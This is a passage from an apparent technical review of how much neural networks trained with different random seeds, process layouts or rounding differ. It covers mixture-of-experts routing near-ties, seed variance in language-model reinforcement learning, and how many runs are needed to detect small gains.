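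These results show that the course of training can be predictable even when training time grows with model size. However, the models must compute different functions, because the larger ones reach a lower loss before rescaling.

### Nearly equal scores, different answers

Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. For example, on a test with two yes-or-no questions, one model might give the right answer a probability of 80% on the first question and 20% on the second, while another model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 0.92, but they assign the higher probability to opposite answers on both questions.

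Real classifiers behave somewhat like this. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (first titled *Calibrated Chaos*), Jordan (2024) trained the same classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

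Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the second half, so their advantage was mostly specific to the images in the first half. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the standard deviation between runs would be just 0.03 points.

The overall accuracy is this stable because errors on different images vary almost independently between runs. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. Such errors average out over a large test set, but the prediction for any one image can still vary by chance from run to run.

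Jordan cites Jiang and colleagues, who found that two runs give different answers about as often as each run is wrong. At 94.4% accuracy, two runs would disagree on roughly 560 of the 10,000 images, though the number of images they classify correctly typically differs by about 20.

Ensembles of language models support the same conclusion, because averaging models helps only if their predictions differ. According to a curve fitted by Kim and colleagues, a single model with 300 million parameters has a loss of about 3.6, and an unlimited ensemble of such models has a loss about 0.26 lower. This reduction is roughly 30 times the standard deviation of the loss between single runs (0.0082).

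Jordan's reassuring result about overall accuracy has exceptions:

- *Short training.* After only 4 passes, the estimated standard deviation on unlimited data was 0.52 points, so some runs were noticeably better than others.
- *Unfamiliar data.* For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the variance was at least six times larger on three test sets that differed systematically from the training data.
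- *Unstable fine-tuning.* Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs each, two sizes of the language model BERT behaved differently. The estimated standard deviation on unlimited data was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one.

### Changing one weight

Kwok and colleagues measured how much training amplifies a tiny change. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made a copy, changed the copy slightly and trained both to the end on identical batches. They then recorded how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, a rise called the barrier. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the loss peaks at 0.9 between them, the barrier is 0.8. A barrier of zero suggests that both networks are in the same low-loss region.

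Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier between two copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Matching the neurons of the two copies did not lower the barriers, and the networks' hidden representations also differed. They therefore probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might find a smaller barrier.

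The most stable variant was both wider and shallower, so width alone may not explain its stability. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made this network even more stable, but did not remove the barriers caused by the earliest changes. The distance between the two copies did not grow exponentially during training, so the factor e^(CT) in the mean-field bounds describes their separation poorly.

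These findings are compatible with the agreement Vyas and colleagues observed. The standard ResNet-20 has at most 64 channels per layer, half the width at which the classifiers on CIFAR-5m became consistent, and it was trained on repeated data. A barrier is also a comparison of weights, while Vyas and colleagues compared predictions and averages over neurons.

Starting from a pretrained model usually makes training more stable, but longer pretraining does not always help. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned the language model OLMo on mathematics problems.

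Amplification also explains why different sources of randomness have similar effects. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two effects were independent and added up, varying both would give 0.0105. But each figure comes from only five runs and is uncertain by about 35%, so these numbers cannot show which source matters more or rule out that the effects add up. Jordan provides stronger evidence from a replication of an earlier experiment on image classifiers, which confirmed that extreme sensitivity to small changes causes the variation, whatever the source of the change.

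### Language models that separate as they improve

The average loss can also hide how the differences between seeds develop during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five model sizes from the PolyPythias collection, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each of 4,662 positions in a text, they computed the KL divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token. They found four phases:

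| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Starting to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly | Getting better at using longer contexts |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 each model's predictions came closer to real text while moving away from those of the other seeds. The seeds agreed closely around step 256 because they had all learned the same crude word frequencies.

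In the last phase, larger models trained from different seeds became more similar to each other faster, while the smallest ones ended about as far apart as they had started. This is consistent with size reducing the effect of the seed, but the larger Pythia models are deeper as well as wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

The seeds converged best on frequent tokens and function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they ended further apart than at the start, when their predictions were all nearly uniform. Rare tokens contribute little to an average over ordinary text, which helps explain why *PolyPythias* found language-model training largely stable, with some exceptions, in the same collection.

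### Abilities that appear in only some runs

On some tasks, runs that differ only in their seed split into separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, one group of runs could add the longer numbers and another could not. The share of successful runs increased gradually as the models grew, but someone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump in ability, or none, depending on the seed.

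Zhao and colleagues also simulated different seeds of a pretrained model, Qwen2.5. They randomized the weights of its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, then trained each version further on news text mixed with a small share of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some of the versions with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero because they did not produce valid answers, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All 80 versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher.

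The two groups also appeared in the models' loss on the MMLU questions, so a strict pass mark did not create them. But the distribution of overall training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so the training loss alone would not have revealed the split.

Larger models were more likely to succeed in both experiments, but greater size can also make a split sharper. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "the dog that can swim will bark" becomes "will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "can the dog that swim will bark?" The question examples in the training data fitted both rules.

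With three layers, accuracy on test sentences that separated the rules clustered around 70%, because the models applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most seeds gave 100% and some gave 0%. The six-layer models had learned to follow a rule reliably, but the seed still affected which one. This resembles the earlier toy model, in which the training data did not distinguish u = 1 from u = −1. Zhao and colleagues increased the depth and kept the width fixed, so the experiment does not show whether wider networks would learn the same rule more consistently across seeds. In a separate counting task, extra width reduced average accuracy over some range of sizes.

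### Behaviour, dynamics and weights

Recurrent networks carry a hidden state from one step of a sequence to the next. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 of them on four tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering a signal or tracking a position, with 50 networks in each setting. Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed low loss, so networks trained on the same task performed about equally well. Huang and colleagues then measured how much they differed in three respects:

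- *Behaviour* is the spread of the networks' losses on unfamiliar inputs. In most tasks, these were sequences twice as long as those in training.
- *Dynamics* is the average difference between the rules by which the networks' hidden states evolve, after allowing for rotations and reflections.
- *Weights* is the distance between the recurrent weight matrices, after renumbering the neurons to match as well as possible.

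The table shows how the differences between seeds changed:

| Change | Behaviour | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| Stronger feature learning | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| Wider network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of width by using μP and keeping the strength of feature learning, γ, constant. Without these controls, widening a network also makes its training lazier, which can make the dynamics of different seeds less alike. The result supports the infinite-width theory in small networks of tens to hundreds of neurons, and extends the evidence to unfamiliar inputs.

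With stronger feature learning (larger γ), the networks moved further from their random starting weights and ended further apart from one another, but they solved the training task in more similar ways. This fits Bordelon and Pehlevan's calculation that feature learning makes the kernel less random. On longer sequences, however, the networks' losses varied more. Huang and colleagues suspect that strong feature learning made them overfit the training task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, Huang and Rajan (2026) stress that similar internal dynamics do not guarantee similar behaviour on new kinds of input.

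## Experiments on repeated mixture-of-experts training

With top-K routing, a tiny difference between two scores can decide which expert processes a token, so training a sparse MoE model twice may not produce the same model. In November 2026, Xin tested this with 80 small training runs, some of which differed only in how they divided the work among several processes.

### Splitting the same computation differently

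Large MoE models train on many chips. With data parallelism, each process handles part of every batch. With expert parallelism, each process holds some of the experts, and the processes send tokens to one another. The layout is how a training job combines the two. It often changes for practical reasons, such as a restart on fewer chips.

The layout would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but a different order of additions changes the rounding. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Training keeps about seven significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic and about three in 16-bit.

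Xin's basic language model has 25 million parameters and uses about 10 million of them for each token. In each of its six layers, the router selects 4 of 16 experts. Xin trained the model on 20 million tokens of educational web text for 1,221 steps under each of nine layouts, which used one to eight processes. Every run started from the same weights and used the same 32 text sequences at any given step. In a preliminary check, repeating a layout gave bit-for-bit identical weights, so the differences between layouts do not come from uncontrolled randomness.

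To judge the size of these differences, Xin also trained models with new starting weights, a new data order, or one starting weight changed by the smallest amount the number format allows. The main measure is the KL divergence between two models' next-token probabilities on 16,384 held-out tokens.

### The same loss from a different model

The table compares each kind of run with the reference run at the end of training:

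| What changed | KL divergence | Relative to a new seed | Same top prediction | Routing decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (new seed) | 0.350 | 1.00 | 66.4% | Not comparable |
| Data order | 0.512 | 1.46 | 59.0% | 96% |
| Layout | 0.280 | 0.80 | 68.9% | 92% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.283 | 0.81 | 68.5% | 93% |

None of this is visible in the loss, which ended between 4.576 and 4.610 for the nine layouts and between 4.582 and 4.626 for the new seeds.

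After eight steps, a new layout had changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 4 × 10⁻⁹, about 25 million times less than a new seed. By step 64, the divergence had grown to 0.02. Changing the number of CPU threads, or moving from 32-bit arithmetic on CPUs to 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU, led to almost the same final difference as a new layout. Some MoE rules, such as load balancing, can also use statistics from each process instead of the whole batch. Switching to per-process statistics caused an early difference about 400 times larger than a new layout did, but the final difference was again 0.28.

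The 92% routing figure includes every decision in which at least one of the four selected experts changed, so it does not mean that nearly all tokens went to entirely new experts.

The layout runs also stayed more closely related to the reference than their predictions suggest. Along the straight line between a layout run's weights and the reference weights, the loss rose by about 0.42, compared with about 3.5 for a run with a new seed. But neurons and experts are also numbered differently in models with different starting weights, and Xin did not report relabelling them first, so part of the larger rise may come from the numbering alone.

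### Near-ties start the divergence

Xin traced the divergence to the router. At step 16, a new layout had changed fewer than 0.1% of the routing decisions. The margin of a decision is the gap between the scores of the lowest-scoring selected expert and the highest-scoring rejected one, divided by the spread of that token's scores. As the theory of near-ties predicts, the changed decisions had much smaller margins than the unchanged ones, with a median of 0.0001 to 0.0002 compared with 0.073.

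The changed decisions then make the two runs' weights differ, which changes more decisions, including some that were not close. From step 128 on, the margin was a poor predictor of which decisions differed.

More experts produce more near-ties, because more of them compete for each place. Xin varied the number of experts while keeping the total and active size of the model fixed, and counted margins below 0.01 as near-ties:

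| Experts | Active experts | Near-ties early in training | Routing decisions changed by a new layout | KL divergence relative to a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.7% | 68% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 6.6% | 94% | 0.81 |
| 32 | 8 | 11.9% | 100% | 0.85 |
| 64 | 16 | 23.3% | 100% | 0.81 |

Part of the rise in changed decisions comes from the strict measure, which counts a decision as changed if any selected expert differs. If each selected expert independently had a 95% chance of staying the same, a set of two would stay unchanged 90% of the time, but a set of sixteen only 44%. Each row also comes from only one seed and one changed layout, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

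The predictions did not differ more from each other as the number of experts grew. Xin suggests that many small experts are largely interchangeable, so a token gets a similar result from a different expert. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment that removed one expert at a time from trained models and measured how much the loss rose. When every training example was new, the loss rose less in models with more experts.

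Training on repeated data made the experts less interchangeable. After 32 passes over the same data, removing an expert from a model with 128 experts hurt performance 2.3 times as much as it did after training on fresh data. With 16 experts, the ratio was only 1.1. Changing the routing may therefore affect the output more in models that train repeatedly on scarce data.

### A dense model barely moves

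Xin also trained a dense model with as many active parameters as the MoE model. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the layout moved its predictions only 12% as far from the reference as changing the seed did. When one weight was changed by the smallest possible amount, the loss did not rise along the straight line between the resulting weights and the reference weights. At step 128, the effect of changing the layout was about 100,000 times smaller than in the MoE model.

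In 16-bit arithmetic, which has larger rounding errors, the dense model's difference grew to 58% of the seed level, while the MoE model's stayed at about 80%. The dense model is therefore much more sensitive to the size of the rounding errors than the MoE model.

Other dense networks are less stable. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make two copies of a small image classifier diverge. Xin's comparison is good evidence that routing makes this kind of language model more sensitive, but it does not show how stable dense networks are in general.

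### Early changes and settled routing

Xin also continued the reference run on a new layout from two checkpoints. Switching at step 128 (10% of training) produced a final difference of about 35% of the seed level and changed 58 to 61% of the routing decisions. Switching at step 1,024 (84% of training) produced a difference of about 2% and changed 15%.

The late switch left only 197 steps for the runs to separate, but this does not explain the whole gap. When the layouts differed from the start, the KL divergence reached 0.02 within 64 steps, about three times what the late switch produced in 197 steps. A falling learning rate was not the cause either, because the learning rate was constant after the first 100 steps. With only two checkpoints, the experiment does not show when the sensitivity fades.

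Larger models also settle much of their routing early, although the studies measure this differently:

- Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters that selects 8 of 64 experts. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of the selected experts matched the final selection, and after 40% of training up to about 80% did. Random selection would give 12.5%.
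- *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) reports up to about 60% agreement with the final routing after 5% of training, for models with 158 million and 679 million parameters.
- In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), agreement rose sharply in the first few thousand steps, and most layers passed 70% by the middle of training.
- Jha and colleagues compared checkpoints 200 steps apart. The share of tokens with the same top expert was at chance level at the first checkpoint, 60% at step 400 and above 95% at the end.

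In *OpenMoE* (2024), the routing stayed almost fixed even after the developers cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. The router assigned tokens to experts mostly by the token's identity rather than the surrounding text, which may be why the change in data had so little effect.

These figures measure stability within one run, not whether a second run would settle on the same routing. If two runs happen to assign tokens differently in the first few hundred steps, early settling could even preserve the difference, because each run then trains its experts on its own assignment, which makes later changes less likely.

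### Loss across seeds

Larger models also show the small spread in loss that Xin observed. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained a dense model and an MoE model, each with 50 million active parameters, five times with different seeds. Jha and colleagues did the same with 80 million active parameters, changing only the starting weights between runs. The table gives the standard deviation of the loss between seeds, averaged over several test sets. The question tests include MMLU.

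| Experiment | Ordinary text, dense | Ordinary text, MoE | Question tests, dense | Question tests, MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Jha and colleagues, fresh data | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Jha and colleagues, 32 passes over the data | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

On ordinary text with fresh data, the MoE models vary as little as the dense ones. Scores on the question tests vary more, and neither architecture is consistently steadier. The gap is clearest with repeated data, where MoE models also overfit more. Each standard deviation comes from only five runs, so it is uncertain by about a third. The setting in the first row may also be unrepresentative, because its MoE model had a higher average loss than the dense one (5.70 against 5.38), whereas Li and colleagues report that MoE models of this size usually do better.

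Some small MoE models vary far more. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) trained a classifier to recognise four emotions from text, speech and motion capture. Over six seeds, its accuracy on about 1,100 test examples ranged from 58.2% to 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If errors on different examples had varied independently between runs, as Jordan found for image classifiers, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4 points. Some runs were therefore really better than others on this test set.

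This result may not carry over to large language models, for several reasons. The classifier had only 3,838 training examples, none of them from the speakers in the test set. The classifier also weighted all seven experts softly and had no load balancing, so the router concentrated on about two of them. Language models usually use top-K routing with load balancing and are trained on far more data.

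Routing may not have caused the spread. In a second version, the three kinds of input interacted before they reached the router, which used more than three experts on average, and accuracy still ranged from 59.3% to 70.9%. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz did not train a version without experts, which could have shown whether the small dataset alone caused the spread.

*More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) does include such a comparison, for small state-space models, which process sequences by updating a hidden state. A model with one expert had nearly the same error on all five seeds, while a model that mixed four experts did better on some seeds and much worse on others. More experts can therefore make training less reliable. However, these models mix whole rules for updating the state, so this too is weak evidence about language models.

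### Matching the experts of different runs

Expert 3 in one run may have the same function as expert 11 in another, so researchers have to match experts between runs before comparing routing across seeds. In one layer of the model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained, one expert handles many geographical names and another handles many words for family members. Testing whether both specialisations would appear again would require a second run, with its experts matched to those of the first.

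Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared training runs with different seeds for a vision model that learned to imitate three larger models, its teachers. Each MoE layer has 15 experts, and the router selects three of them. For each seed, they recorded how often each teacher's task activated each expert, then matched the experts to those of the first seed as closely as possible. The patterns were similar across seeds. In the early and middle layers, different teachers used clearly different groups of experts, while the deepest layer was more mixed.

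This suggests that a division of labour can recur, but the evidence consists of heatmaps without a numerical score. Matching also makes any two runs look more alike, because it picks the best of more than a trillion possible orders. A comparison with randomly shuffled patterns would show how much of the similarity is real. The router also received a label for the current teacher, which a language model's router normally doesn't get, and this label gave every run the same obvious way to divide the work.

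In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) compared weights instead. Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Tran and colleagues first asked which changes to a layer with softmax routing leave its function the same. Reordering the experts does, and so does adding the same amount to every router score, since scores of 2 and 1 give the same softmax weights as 5 and 4. They proved that, under certain conditions, the routing allows no other such changes if at least two experts are active. Shifting all the scores doesn't change the loss barrier between two models, so only the order of the experts matters for it.

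Their method matches experts by the similarity of either their router vectors or their internal weights, then matches the neurons within each pair of experts. With four experts, they could check the method against all 24 possible orders. In image classifiers with soft routing, it reduced the barrier on average by at least 96% as much as the best order did. After matching, they found low-loss paths between image models and between language models, with both soft and top-2 routing.

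These runs were not fully independent, because Tran and colleagues put new, randomly initialized MoE layers into an existing Transformer and trained only those layers. In the experiments with a pretrained Transformer and one MoE layer, the router therefore received the same hidden vectors in every run. Two MoE models pretrained separately from scratch would also develop different hidden vectors, which makes matching harder. A low-loss path between two models also doesn't show that they give the same answers.

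### The missing comparison with dense models

The evidence on loss is the strongest. When trained on fresh data, sparse MoE language models vary in loss between seeds about as little as dense ones, at least at the small sizes tested.

Xin found that a tiny disturbance changes an MoE model's predictions far more than a dense model's, but a new seed changes both by about the same amount. The KL divergence between seeds was 0.350 for the MoE model and 0.365 for the dense one. Routing therefore makes it much harder to reproduce a model's predictions from the same seed.

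These models trained on only about two tokens per active parameter, whereas Jha and colleagues used 20. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of dense language models with different seeds first become less similar and later more similar, so the 80% figure could change with longer training.

Routing is the least reproducible of the four. Any disturbance early in training changes its details, but a broad division of labour may still recur once the experts are matched. No experiment here tests that in pretrained language models.

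Almost nothing is known about whether repeated training produces models that behave alike. Jha and colleagues' models answered most test questions at chance level, so we can learn little from their steady accuracy. In Xin's experiment, two layouts gave the same most likely next token 69% of the time. If agreement were independent from token to token, they would produce the same ten tokens in a row only about 2% of the time. But models can word their answers differently and still behave alike, and none of these studies compared the models' behaviour, such as which requests they refuse.

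A test of the infinite-width theory would need dense and MoE models at several widths, with several seeds each, and a comparison of their predictions on the same inputs. Xin's larger MoE models provide a small part of that evidence. As width rose from 256 to 384 and 512, the reported ratios imply a KL divergence between seeds of about 0.35, 0.32 and 0.33. If the variance between seeds fell in inverse proportion to width, this divergence would roughly halve when the width doubled. But the larger models also had more layers, and Vyas and colleagues needed a width of about 4,000 before dense Transformers gave consistent results on Wikipedia text. Without dense models at the same three sizes, it is impossible to tell whether routing kept the divergence from falling or the networks were too narrow.

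## Repeated runs of reinforcement learning on language models

Two RL runs from the same checkpoint train on different sampled answers, which is enough to produce different policies in toy models. Testing whether this also happens in language models requires repeating the whole training run, which takes a lot of compute. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, needed 256 GPUs for about 44 hours to train a 32-billion-parameter model once. Studies of this kind therefore tend to use only three seeds.

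### Three runs from one checkpoint

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test whose input was shorter than a chosen limit, and 0 otherwise. They repeated training three times for each of three limits, one of which was high enough to include every test. Runs with the same model size started from the same checkpoint, so the random seed could only affect training itself, for instance through the sampled answers.

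After 6,000 steps, the larger model solved about 62% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most about 0.5 percentage points. For the smaller model, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points.

*MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an MoE model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, to improve machine-learning programs. Each method was run with three seeds, which changed the order of the tasks and the sampled answers. When the reward depended only on final success, the three trained models succeeded in 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of attempts at new tasks similar to those in training. With a second method, which also rewarded individual tool calls, the success rates were 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8%. The standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the choice of method mattered far more than the seed.

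*LODESTAR* (2026) uses RL to steer a frozen language model through its prompt. The scores of three runs with differently seeded training data had a standard deviation of 0.54 points. A fourth run reused the first run's data and scored within 0.10 points of it, even though it sampled different answers and rounded its sums differently. Randomness during training apparently mattered less than the choice of data, but one rerun is weak evidence.

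Chance mattered more in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), which uses RL to adjust an input image for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. All runs began with the same image and differed only in the order of the prompts and the sampled answers. On four tasks, the standard deviation across runs was 1.7 to 3.1 points. On a fifth, which tests tool use, the three runs scored between 68.4% and 83.2%. Scores on that task stayed within 1.6 points for two more widely used ways of adapting the model, so the task alone does not explain the spread.

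All these standard deviations are rough. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 1 point measured from three runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true value between 0.5 and 6.3 points. The code and tool-use results are more convincing together than separately, because ten combinations of model, reward and test set all had standard deviations of about 1 point or less.

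### Similar scores, different failures

Runs with similar overall scores can still differ in how their programs fail. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues also recorded why programs failed on the 123 hardest problems. With the strictest reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's overall score varied by only 0.2 points between seeds, but it wrote incorrect programs 49.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Programs that ran out of time or memory made up 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

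Part of this contrast comes from the smaller set of problems, since 3.3% of 123 is only four problems. But every program is correct, incorrect, too demanding or unreadable, so the four shares add up to 100%. If the incorrect share varies by 3.3 points and the too-demanding share by 0.9, the other two together must vary by at least 2.4 points, though little of that variation affects the overall score.

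The reward changed behaviour more than the seed did. With the loosest of the three rewards, 17.3% of programs on the hard problems were too demanding, about twice as many as with the strictest. The overall scores were almost identical (61.7% and 61.6%), so they did not reveal this difference.

Runs can also reach similar scores with different trained parameters. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, three runs on school mathematics problems scored within three points of one another but produced different images. Some dense networks likewise reach the same loss with different weights when trained from different seeds.

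### How many runs a two-point gain needs

The more results vary between runs, the more runs a researcher needs before trusting a small improvement. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about RL on small budgets, Verma (2026) calculates this number for a standard deviation σ of about 5 points.

Suppose someone compares two training recipes with n runs each. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. Verma wants the true gain Δ to equal 2.8 standard errors of that difference. Of these, 1.96 ensure that chance alone produces such a large difference only 5% of the time, and the other 0.84 ensure that a real gain passes the test 80% of the time. Solving for n gives

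n ≈ 2.8² · 2σ² / Δ².

For σ = 5 and Δ = 2, this is 7.84 × 50 / 4 = 98, or 99 runs per recipe with less rounding. A gain of 3 points needs 44 runs and a gain of 5 points needs 16, because n grows with the square of σ/Δ. Applying the same formula to the other studies gives very different answers:

| Study | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs per recipe for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
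| Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | up to 0.5 | 1 |
| Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 0.7 to 1.0 | 2 to 4 |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.0 | 2 to 4 |
| *LODESTAR* | 0.54 | 2 |
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, four tasks | 1.7 to 3.1 | 12 to 38 |
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, tool use | 7.4 | 215 |
| Verma | 5 | 99 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because the formula treats σ as known, and nobody can estimate a spread from one run.

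Verma stresses that σ must be the spread between independent training runs, excluding variation between checkpoints of one run and variation from the choice of test questions. But the book's own data suggest that evaluation noise accounts for part of the 5 points.

In one of its tables, each model answers 30 questions from a mathematics competition, worth 3.3 points each, under up to four seeds. The trained models' scores have standard deviations of 2.7 to 11.7 points. Two models without this training have standard deviations of 3.2 and 4.1 points. These two cannot differ between training runs, so their spread must come from the random sampling of answers during the test. Verma's example of a training method with unusually low variance also matches two rows of this table.

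The variances of independent sources of noise add. If the total standard deviation is 5 points and evaluation contributes 4.1, training contributes only √(25 − 16.8) ≈ 2.9. Testing each model many more times would then reduce the number of runs required from 99 to about 33.

The evaluation in *MLToolBench* was steadier. Yu and colleagues tested every model on 25 tasks, with ten attempts at each. If each of the 250 attempts succeeded independently with probability 48%, evaluation alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.2 points, three times what they observed. Presumably the model solves most tasks either nearly always or almost never, which makes the total more predictable. Yu and colleagues also used the same evaluation seeds for every run.

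Choosing which checkpoint to report adds another source of error. Scores rise and fall during a run, so reporting the best one favours checkpoints that were lucky on the test. Verma describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% when the same checkpoint was tested on 500. Yu et al. and *LODESTAR* avoid this by always testing the final checkpoint.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

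Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers instead of its own. To show that RL makes outcomes more variable than supervised fine-tuning does, an experiment would have to start both methods from the same checkpoint, repeat each several times and change nothing else. None of the studies discussed here does this, so the question remains open.

Separate studies of supervised fine-tuning report a similar range of variation between runs. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) taught three models of about 7 billion parameters each to program with an unfamiliar software library. It repeated the process four times per model, with newly generated training data each time, and found standard deviations of 0.33 to 1.49 points.

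Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a much larger spread when they fine-tuned MoE models to reason in Greek. Three runs with identical data scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They always used the most likely next token during evaluation, so random sampling did not cause the difference. In the weakest run, 41% of answers lacked the requested format, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. But the models from all three runs reasoned in Greek, so the behaviour the training was meant to teach was much more stable than the score.

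The seed in that experiment set the data order and the starting values of a small set of added weights. The code-RL runs added no random weights, which may be one reason their scores varied less. A study comparing RL with supervised fine-tuning would need to control for this difference.

RL may also keep runs close together because it mostly works with behaviour that the checkpoint already shows. In Verma's experiments, the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt rose by about 2 points, while the chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts fell by about 3. Verma interprets this as sharpening, in which training makes the model's best existing answers more likely and its rare answers less likely. However, by the book's own calculation, establishing a change of 2 points takes many runs.

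Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a clearer example. When they trained a fine-tuned checkpoint further with RL, the share of answers without the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%. A control run with random rewards brought no such improvement, so the reward was responsible. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning, and 98.2% of the reasoning stayed in the language of the question. A habit that does not affect the reward can evidently survive RL, though we cannot tell from one run whether it always would.

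### When sampling and training use different experts

Most RL systems use one program to sample answers quickly and another to compute the gradients. The two hold the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In an MoE model, these rounding differences can also change which experts the router picks when their scores are nearly equal, and the training program then updates experts that were not used to generate the answer.

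In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers, to answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference program, then ran the answers through the training program. The two programs chose different experts in about 10% of routing decisions, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

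The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

Coarser rounding makes the disagreement worse. When Verma sampled from a version of the same model with weights compressed to 4 bits, about 31% of tokens went to a different top expert. For one token, the two probabilities differed by a factor of 825.

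These differences matter because the training algorithm uses the ratio of the two probabilities. If a token had probability 0.20 when the model sampled it and has 0.30 now, the ratio is 1.5. The algorithm scales the token's update by this ratio, but skips the token once the ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update, a rule called clipping. An expert switch can change the ratio as much as learning does.

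The weights also change between sampling and training, because developers usually split a large batch of answers into several updates. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that after each update to a mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of the experts that process a given answer are different. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that rounding differences and outdated samples both affect routing, which amplifies their effects.

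### Routing replay and sequence-level ratios

One remedy is to record which experts the model used while sampling and make the training program reuse them. Suppose the router selects two experts per token, and expert A has a clear lead, with B and C almost tied for second. If the model used A and B when it sampled a token, training also uses A and B, even if C now scores slightly higher than B. The training program still computes the weights of A and B from its own scores, so the router can keep learning.

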